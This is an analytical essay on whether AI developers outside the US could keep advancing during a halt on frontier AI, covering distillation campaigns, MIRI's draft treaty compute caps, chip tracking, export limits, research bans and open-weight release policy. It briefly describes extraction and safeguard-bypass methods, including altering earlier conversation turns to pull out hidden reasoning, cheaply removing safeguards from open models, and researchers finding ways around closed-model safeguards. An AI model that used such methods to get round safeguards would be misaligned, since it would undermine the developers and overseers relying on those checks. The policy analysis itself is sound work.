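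The largest campaigns collected more than enough tokens for distillation. Epoch AI notes that around 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and that MiniMax may have got 100 billion from its exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report would come to only about 1 billion tokens if they were as long as MiniMax's, so that campaign may have been an experiment. DeepSeek's July campaign was far larger.

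Lambert explains why even plentiful data may add less than headlines suggest. Developers use distilled answers mostly for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model starts learning a new skill from about a million worked examples. A long process of filtering, further data generation and reinforcement learning follows. As developers have scaled up reinforcement learning, fine-tuning's share of final performance has fallen. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that frontier outputs help a model learn to reason, but calls their effect oversold and doubts that Chinese progress would slow much without them.

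ByteDance is a natural comparison because its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). It is not among the seven companies in Anthropic's September report. Epoch AI guesses that one of its models, Doubao Pro, is inefficient for its size, as one would expect of a company that gave up a useful shortcut. But this is a guess about one model, and ByteDance is much richer than Moonshot, so it had less reason to economize.

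### Why outsiders might stall

Developers behind the frontier have mostly copied methods, which takes fewer resources than discovering them. Epoch AI argues that a developer with little compute could pass the frontier only by innovating faster, since replicating methods and training on others' outputs mainly help it catch up. It sees no reason to expect such innovation from developers with little compute. Most of the compute at AI companies goes to experiments, and companies with a lot of compute developed modern transformer models, scaling laws and reasoning models. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

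Followers also concentrate on the newest models. When Anthropic released a model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Lambert thinks distilled data helps most when a model enters a new field, such as the physics tested by CritPt, a benchmark on which the American companies are far ahead. An outsider working beyond the level at which the leaders stopped would have no stronger model to get examples from.

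Cheap models might also stall. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes proposes that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls threefold each year mainly because developers distill newer, better frontier models into small ones. If he is right, small models would keep improving for a while after the leaders stopped, then level off a little below the last frontier models. Running costs would also fall more slowly, because there would be no new frontier model to distill.

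### Why outsiders might go on

After an American halt, the outsiders would include several companies that already train very large models, such as Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute as saying K3 had cut China's gap to "a matter of weeks". The gap is longer by most of the measurements, but an organization that can train such a model has the data pipelines, engineers and experience to train another.

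These companies could also keep learning from each other because they publish their methods and weights, and open models can replace closed ones as teachers. The American company Thinking Machines used examples generated by Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that public projects have had trouble updating their recipes to use the strongest ones. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback, worse for independent companies than for large technology firms with their own data.

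Zhipu's work on hacking supports the same conclusion. The company tried to extract hacking skill from Fable, gave up when Anthropic's safeguards degraded the answers, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview, which the public cannot use. Yet according to Ruberry, Anthropic also warned that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivaled Mythos in hacking. Zhipu reached that level without using Mythos, although it had help from other strong models.

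The case that outsiders could continue is much weaker if the halt binds both the United States and China. The companies with the largest teams outside America are nearly all Chinese, and a joint halt would stop them too. The remaining developers could download the last open models, but few have trained a model near that size. Premise 5 is therefore fairly plausible for an American pause but doubtful, at least for some years, for a joint one.

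### What would tell the two cases apart

Tighter access to the leaders' models is already a partial test of whether outsiders could continue without them. Anthropic now has Claude summarize its reasoning, and since Fable 5.1 it has stopped new accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to extract hidden reasoning. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that distilled abilities may not last as such defenses improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If followers depend on distillation, their lag should grow over the next few releases. By Raschka's count, the lag instead fell from 95 days for K3 in July to 64 for K3.1 Pro in November, but Moonshot may have collected K3.1 Pro's training data before the defenses changed.

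A cleaner way to measure the benefit of distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, would be to train a model twice by the same recipe, once with those outputs and once without, and count the extra compute the second run needs to match the first. Olmo 3, an open project that used distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but it also changed other things, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold gain as an upper bound on the benefit of distillation.

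The best evidence that outsiders could continue alone would be an outsider reaching an important new ability before any leader. K3 passed Fable 5 in a ranking of code for web pages, which shows that a follower can lead on a familiar task, but not that a follower can develop a new ability, as OpenAI did with reasoning models.

### Research done by open models

So far, outsiders' research labor has been mostly human. If a released model could improve training methods, its holders could add to that labor by running as many copies as their chips allowed, and no halt could take those copies away. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI progress before any system can automate AI research, partly because such a system might produce much stronger successors within months or a few years.

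Chinese companies already use AI for this work, including American AI. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to build training environments and study model architectures. Zhipu used it to write tasks, score training data and judge its models' answers, and SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. These companies have strong models of their own, so their use of Claude suggests that it was still noticeably better for research in mid-2026. If Claude stayed on sale during a halt, they could keep using it for this work.

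The evidence on open models is mixed. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 came fairly close to Fable 5 at improving another model by further training, a task similar to real AI research. CAISI's results are less favorable. On PortBench, which is only a proxy for research ability, GLM-5.2 scored about half as high as Claude Mythos Preview and no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model two months older. Both open and closed models have improved since these tests.

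How much such labor would speed research depends on whether it can make up for scarce compute. If methods kept improving at their past pace and compute stayed fixed, the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 would take almost two years. If research speed grows with the square root of labor, ten times as much labor would cut that to about seven months. But if every promising idea needs a large test run, the extra labor would mostly be idle for lack of chips, and the step would take nearly as long as before.

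A large outsider would probably run short of chips for experiments first. A tenth of Huawei's Horinger data center could run about 300 copies of K3. The other nine tenths would have to test everything proposed by the agents running on those copies.

Before a halt, AI research labor favors the leaders, who have the best models and the most chips to run them. Epoch AI expects this to widen their advantage over the next few years. A halt that covered research would reverse the effect, because the leaders would have to stop using their models for research while outsiders continued. The outsiders would then depend on the best weights released before the halt. If open models trail closed ones by six to eight months, governments would have about that long after a closed model could first do most AI research by itself to prevent the release of an equally capable open model. An American halt alone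 could not prevent that, because the companies most likely to release such a model are Chinese.

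## What compute thresholds and chip controls still protect, and for how long

Governments can control compute by capping the FLOP a developer may use in a single training run, tracking large stocks of chips and how their owners use them, or stopping new chips and chip-making machines from leaving the few countries that supply them. A cap alone limits only developers who obey it. Tracking chips lets inspectors catch those who cheat, and export limits also affect countries that never agreed to the cap.

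Efficiency gains weaken all three at different speeds. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI combines them and gives exact numbers, so its protection can be estimated.

### What the draft would ban

The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and could carry out smaller runs freely. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

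MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement also lists a ban on post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a parallel version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, counts any further training of a model that existed when the treaty took effect as post-training, so the limit would cover downloaded models. At six operations per active weight per token, 10²³ FLOP would train Kimi K3 on about 160 billion more tokens, roughly 1% of what Moonshot used when it built K2.5 on an earlier model. That is too few to build a true successor to K3 this way but enough for fine-tuning. A million worked examples of 10,000 tokens each would take about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, too little to require a report.

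MIRI's limits are much lower than the thresholds in existing law. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for models with systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 defines frontier models as those above 10²⁶. Both laws place extra duties on developers who exceed the threshold, but neither bans training above it. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put it below California's threshold. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at about 4 and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would not be allowed under MIRI's limits.

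MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it has been trained, and by then it may be too late to contain it. Developers can estimate training FLOP in advance. Choosing a FLOP limit is harder, because nobody knows how much compute would produce superintelligence. Scaling laws predict how well a larger model will predict text, but they don't show when it will become dangerous, and they assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. MIRI expected the agreement to take one to two years to come into force, during which models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would become more capable.

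MIRI says its thresholds are a gamble. It assumes that 10²⁴ FLOP, the upper threshold, is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods known when the agreement starts, and that 10²² FLOP, the lower one, would be too little even after some illegal research.

### How long the cap keeps out a known capability

The table shows how many years it would take for a capability first trained with a given amount of compute to come within the 10²⁴ limit. Each figure is ln(*C*/10²⁴)/ln *r*, where *C* is the original training compute and *r* is the factor by which the compute needed falls each year.

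| Starting point | Training compute (FLOP) | 3× a year | 10× a year | 20× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The most important assumption is that catch-up progress would continue at the same speed during a halt. A halt would cut off much of what followers now get from the leaders, so catching up could take considerably longer. If progress slowed to 1.5× a year, it would take about ten years before a model at GPT-5's level could be trained within the limit. The limit on post-training would also slow progress, since many recent gains came from that stage.

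Another assumption is that the original run needed all the compute it used. Grok 4's run probably didn't, because Qwen3-235B matched it with far less. The last row is therefore the better guide to how long the cap would keep out Grok 4's level of capability, but the 60× rate doesn't suit that row because the rate includes gains from removing waste.

The compute needed to match a model also starts falling when the model comes out, which may be long before a halt. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so if that compute falls 10× a year, training a model as good as GPT-5 would fit under the cap around June 2027. MIRI published the draft agreement in November 2025 and estimated that it would take effect between late 2026 and late 2027. The cap could therefore allow models as good as GPT-5 almost from the start.

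That would not defeat the agreement's main purpose. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, and it sets the limit below today's frontier only as a precaution. The table therefore shows how fast this precaution weakens, not how long superintelligence would stay out of reach. That depends on the rate of frontier progress, which is probably slower.

### Lower caps and falling caps

A more cautious government could start with a lower cap. Cutting it tenfold adds ln 10/ln *r* years of protection, where *r* is the annual efficiency gain. That is about two years at 3× a year, one year at 10× and seven months at 60×. At 10× a year, if the European threshold of 10²⁵ were a ban, developers could train a given capability under it a year sooner than under MIRI's cap.

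A cap could also fall every year to keep pace with efficiency. Under MIRI's draft, a technical body would test new models and update the thresholds, and its director could make emergency changes that last up to thirty days without the governing council's approval. But if efficiency improves 10× a year, keeping the same capabilities out of reach would mean lowering the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in two years and to 10²⁰ in four. At 3× a year, the same reductions would take about four and eight years.

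MIRI set the monitoring threshold at 10²² partly because hobbyists would not cross it by accident. A cap that low would restrict ordinary researchers and small companies, and could ban harmless specialized models unless the council exempted them, as the draft allows. The technical body would also have to know how fast methods were improving, but illegal projects would keep secret the improvements it most needed to know about.

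### Counting chips

A compute cap protects only to the extent that inspectors can find runs that exceed it. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes giving countries 120 days to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and requiring them to update a register of the chips at least every 90 days. Inspectors could require operators to switch off any chips whose use could not be verified. Monitoring of new chips would begin at the factory.

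Some plans would track only new chips, because these will soon outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues reject this approach, arguing that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, which new production does not reduce.

The 16-H100 threshold follows from the training cap of 10²⁴ operations. Running nonstop, 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach the cap at full speed, and about five years at the 40% of peak speed typical of large runs. MIRI thinks a run that long might be detected, but admits that inspectors probably could not reliably find every cluster of this size.

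Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the same result, so a tenfold gain in efficiency would cut the cluster's 730 days to 73, and a hundredfold gain would cut them to about a week. Keeping the same protection would mean monitoring ever smaller clusters. If efficiency improves 3× a year, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years. MIRI puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer computers, so the limit would reach a single home computer in about three and a half to four and a half years, or in around two years if efficiency improves 10× a year. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

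The cluster rule also limits the use of open-weight models, at least for now. Hyperstack's full copy of Kimi K3 used 32 H100s, twice what the rule allows, so anyone running K3 that way outside a monitored facility would break it. But models that fit on a gaming card need far less hardware than the rule's limit, and developers keep making such models more capable.

Even countries that comply would still have the chips. A hundred thousand H100s could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about a month, so a country that broke the agreement could move quickly. The draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, but a country willing to build a superintelligence might not give it. Scher and colleagues consider scrapping the chips and factories instead, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using current AI, and rely on inspection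 and the threat of enforcement to discourage cheating.

### Restricting research

Every estimate so far depends on *r*, so the most direct way to make thresholds and chip controls protect for longer is to lower *r*. Scher and colleagues would ban some AI research and monitor more of it, although they write that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They propose this because AI improves through both compute and algorithms, so limiting only one would let progress continue through the other. They worry more about a sudden advance than about steady progress, because a sudden advance could make the thresholds obsolete without warning.

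If Anyone Builds It lists the research it would restrict:

- better methods for training frontier models, including methods for producing and selecting data
- training spread across many sites or designed for consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- better AI chips and better ways to make them

An international agency would decide which projects in these areas to ban and which to allow under supervision. MIRI describes a narrower rule covering only methods that significantly raise capability toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute needed. This would do less damage to ordinary science, but it would also allow many small improvements, which can add up, judging by the evidence about algorithms.

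The list of permitted algorithms would apply this policy to legal training runs. A developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP could use only methods that existed before the agreement, and inspectors with access to its code would check for anything newer. A newer method would break the rules and show that someone had done banned research. But inspectors wouldn't check the code for smaller runs, so a hidden project could still use them to test ideas, and Barnett's catalogue suggests that many past innovations took no more than 10²² FLOP.

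Data is another weak point. Patel and Han found that in small runs, better data had raised efficiency far more than better recipes, and people can collect and filter text on ordinary computers. The draft gives inspectors supervised access to data. A ban on data research would be much harder to enforce than to write, because companies clean and label text for many reasons unrelated to frontier AI.

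Scher and colleagues think the research ban is enforceable because few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors could interview them, protect whistleblowers and keep track of where they work. David Luan, who led an AI laboratory at Amazon, gave an estimate that supports this argument, saying he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model with a huge budget. The small number of skilled people may matter less as AI takes over more research. If a downloaded model could do the work of a skilled researcher, interviews would miss most of the labor.

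The closest precedent is American law on nuclear weapons, which since 1946 has treated some information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Even that rule is legally uncertain. In 1979 the government dropped its case against a publication that planned to reveal how a hydrogen bomb works, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech. Nuclear secrets also mostly come from government laboratories, while machine-learning methods come from companies and universities worldwide and appear openly online.

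If the restrictions cut progress to 1.5× a year, the cap would keep developers from reaching GPT-5's level for a decade instead of under two years, so even an imperfectly enforced ban could do more than a much lower cap. But nobody has tested whether governments could slow progress that much.

### Runs too small to police

A second reader of MIRI's post raised the more basic objection that 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough to build a superintelligence. A single H100 could perform that much computation in little more than a day. No government could police runs that small, so the reader argues that planners should choose a strategy that doesn't depend on policing them.

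The objection is correct about enforcement. If a run of 10²⁰ FLOP were enough and outsiders knew how to do it, neither a compute cap nor a register of chips would help. Scher and colleagues concede a similar point about other approaches to AI, which they expect would need far less compute than today's methods. If one of these approaches succeeded, the agreement would fail, which is one reason to restrict research into them.

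But the cap can be worth having even if it doesn't work in every case. If superintelligence takes 10²⁷ FLOP with known methods, the cap and the register of chips both help. If it takes 10²⁰ FLOP with methods nobody has discovered, protection depends on preventing their discovery. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. The reader's objection is a reason not to rely on the cap for decades, since each year of progress makes it more likely that a small run would be enough.

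### Export limits

Caps and inspections need a government's cooperation, so for countries that refuse, the draft treaty relies on suppliers. If Anyone Builds It would by default bar members from selling AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to anyone outside the treaty. Members could sell each other chips freely, subject to tracking, but the agency would assess each sale of chip-making equipment for the risk that the buyer would leave the treaty.

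Export limits slow the growth of an outsider's compute but don't affect the chips it already has. For an outsider with a tenth of the compute it needs, the earlier estimate was that perfect controls would add a delay of about fifteen months if algorithms improved threefold a year. The table extends that estimate to other rates of algorithmic improvement, again comparing frozen compute with compute that grows fivefold a year.

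| Yearly fall in compute needed | Months to catch up, compute frozen | Months to catch up, compute growing | Delay from controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 68 | 14 | 54 |
| 3× | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| 10× | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 20× | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Export controls delay outsiders by only a few months when algorithmic progress is fast, but by years when it is slow, because new chips are then an outsider's main way to advance. Controls and research restrictions therefore strengthen each other, and a government that stopped restricting research would lose much of the value of its chip controls. In practice, some chips get past the controls, so the delays in the last column are upper limits.

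The limits also come too late to prevent some runs. If the chips at Huawei's Horinger data center, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, worked together at 40% of peak speed, they could reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. A run the size of GPT-5's would take around 19 days, and one the size of Grok 4's about five months. If the United States halted alone, China would already have enough chips for such runs, and export controls could affect only how far it went beyond them.

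If the United States and China agreed to a joint halt and Taiwan enforced it, an outsider would have almost nowhere to buy chips. The rest of the world has had about 18% of AI compute since 2022, some of it owned by American companies. The treaty would have to cover those chips too, but they are a smaller problem than China's chips would be if the United States halted alone.

The chokepoints may not last. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more chips will spread and the more alternative suppliers may appear. Their proposed ban on research into better chips is meant partly to keep new suppliers from emerging, but members could enforce it only on themselves.

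### Limits on releasing weights

Compute thresholds and chip controls don't stop anyone from copying a model that already exists. To enforce a halt at a given level of capability, governments would also have to stop developers from publishing weights at that level. That decision would fall mainly to China because its companies release the strongest open models.

Z.ai delayed the open release of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of additional safety evaluation because of the model's hacking skills, then published the weights on August 28, 2026, according to ITHome's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The license requires a security review only of organizations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to sell the model as a service to others. The delay shows that an open developer can check a model before an irreversible release, but two weeks did little to extend the protective margin,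 and a license clause for very large companies would not stop a criminal group.

China's government may go further and restrict overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open ones. Officials led by the Ministry of Commerce discussed this with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in June and early July (The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026)). The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect. In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system. Developers of basic open tools would only have to file a notice, those with more advanced models would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay private or within China. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, also reported that Beijing was weighing controls on model weights.

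These talks appear intended to protect a national asset, but restricting a model to domestic use could affect people outside China the same way a safety rule would. Developers inside China would still have access to the model, and any one of them could leak it.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing can stop releases but has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. President Xi Jinping called for both in a July speech. Webster doubts that fear of political dissent would cause a crackdown, because the government already monitors the Chinese internet closely, but he thinks the risk of cyberattacks on China might. That risk has not yet led to a crackdown, and Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November.

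The American approach has a larger gap. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary process that gives the government up to 30 days of access to the most advanced models before release. The White House finished the framework in August and showed it to companies without publishing it. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026) reports that it covers only closed models, and that two people at the meeting with companies said the government would not test open ones for now. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports the same exemption. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, added that open models might face review later if their capabilities jumped. The framework was still unpublished in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the range of models covered among the things the public did not know.

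The exemption makes some sense, because the framework targets models with the strongest hacking abilities and American open models trail the frontier. But for the purpose of a halt, it is backwards, because governments can have a closed model withdrawn after release, but not an open one.

Congress has focused instead on Chinese open-weight models. In a November report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party warn that people can download such a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, after which it is very hard to trace (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They estimate that removing a model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in compute. They also say it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind in critical areas, above all hacking. Their evidence includes Anthropic's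 report on GLM-5.3, but that report implies a lag of five months, only slightly less than six, so the stronger warning is about what such a model can do.

The report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, keeping lists of the AI components in software, and building American open-weight models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). These measures would make American companies less dependent on China. But outsiders would keep the copies they already have, and a successful American open-weight program would give them more models to download.

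### The case for openness

Stopping releases would have drawbacks. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia argue that open models increase competition, help with cyber defense and keep a few closed companies from dominating the market. All three have commercial reasons to argue this, but the concern about depending on a few closed companies is sound. When the American government had Fable and Mythos withdrawn in June, every customer lost access at once. Someone running an open model on their own chips does not face that risk.

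Open models have also helped defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, says systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that tests AI models, calls this overstated, because criminals can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

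SaferAI's tests support his concern about misuse. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or risky biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test. Far.ai, also a nonprofit, found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of closed models from xAI and Google, but those companies can fix the flaws they learn about.

Openness brings the greatest benefits for models below the dangerous level, which include most of those that businesses and researchers use. A rule that blocked the release only of models above a tested level of hacking or biological capability would keep most of those benefits. A government with authority over the leading open developers would have to impose the rule and update it as defenses improved.

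### Using the margin to prepare

If a capability will spread anyway, the time before it does may be best spent preparing for it. Heim and Pilz want leading developers to tell governments early about dangerous abilities and to build defensive tools with their stronger models. A stronger model could, for example, find flaws in widely used software before weaker models can exploit them. Heim and Pilz support limiting access to compute mainly to gain time for this work. The exception is abilities that are inherently hard to defend against, for which they want governments to prepare stricter controls in advance.

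Hacking is the best current example. In the roughly five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, Anthropic could give defenders a head start. In July, Mythos was still open only to some trusted American organizations, so companies outside that group had no head start. Five months is long enough to fix many flaws in major software, but much too short for every hospital and small company to install the fixes.

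A halt can fit this approach because it would stop the leaders from creating the next dangerous ability while they used their existing models to defend against the last one. But it would also end the supply of stronger defensive models, which would be a problem if outsiders kept improving their own.

Scher and colleagues reply that defense will not always be possible. They suggest that attack may stay much easier than defense for biological weapons, and they expect superintelligence to create at least one danger that nobody can prepare for in time. Even where defenders have the advantage in the long run, attackers may have it for a while. Better defenses would reduce the harm from an outsider who matches today's models, and they could increase the protection that a five-month margin provides. They would do much less against an outsider who went on to build something far more capable.
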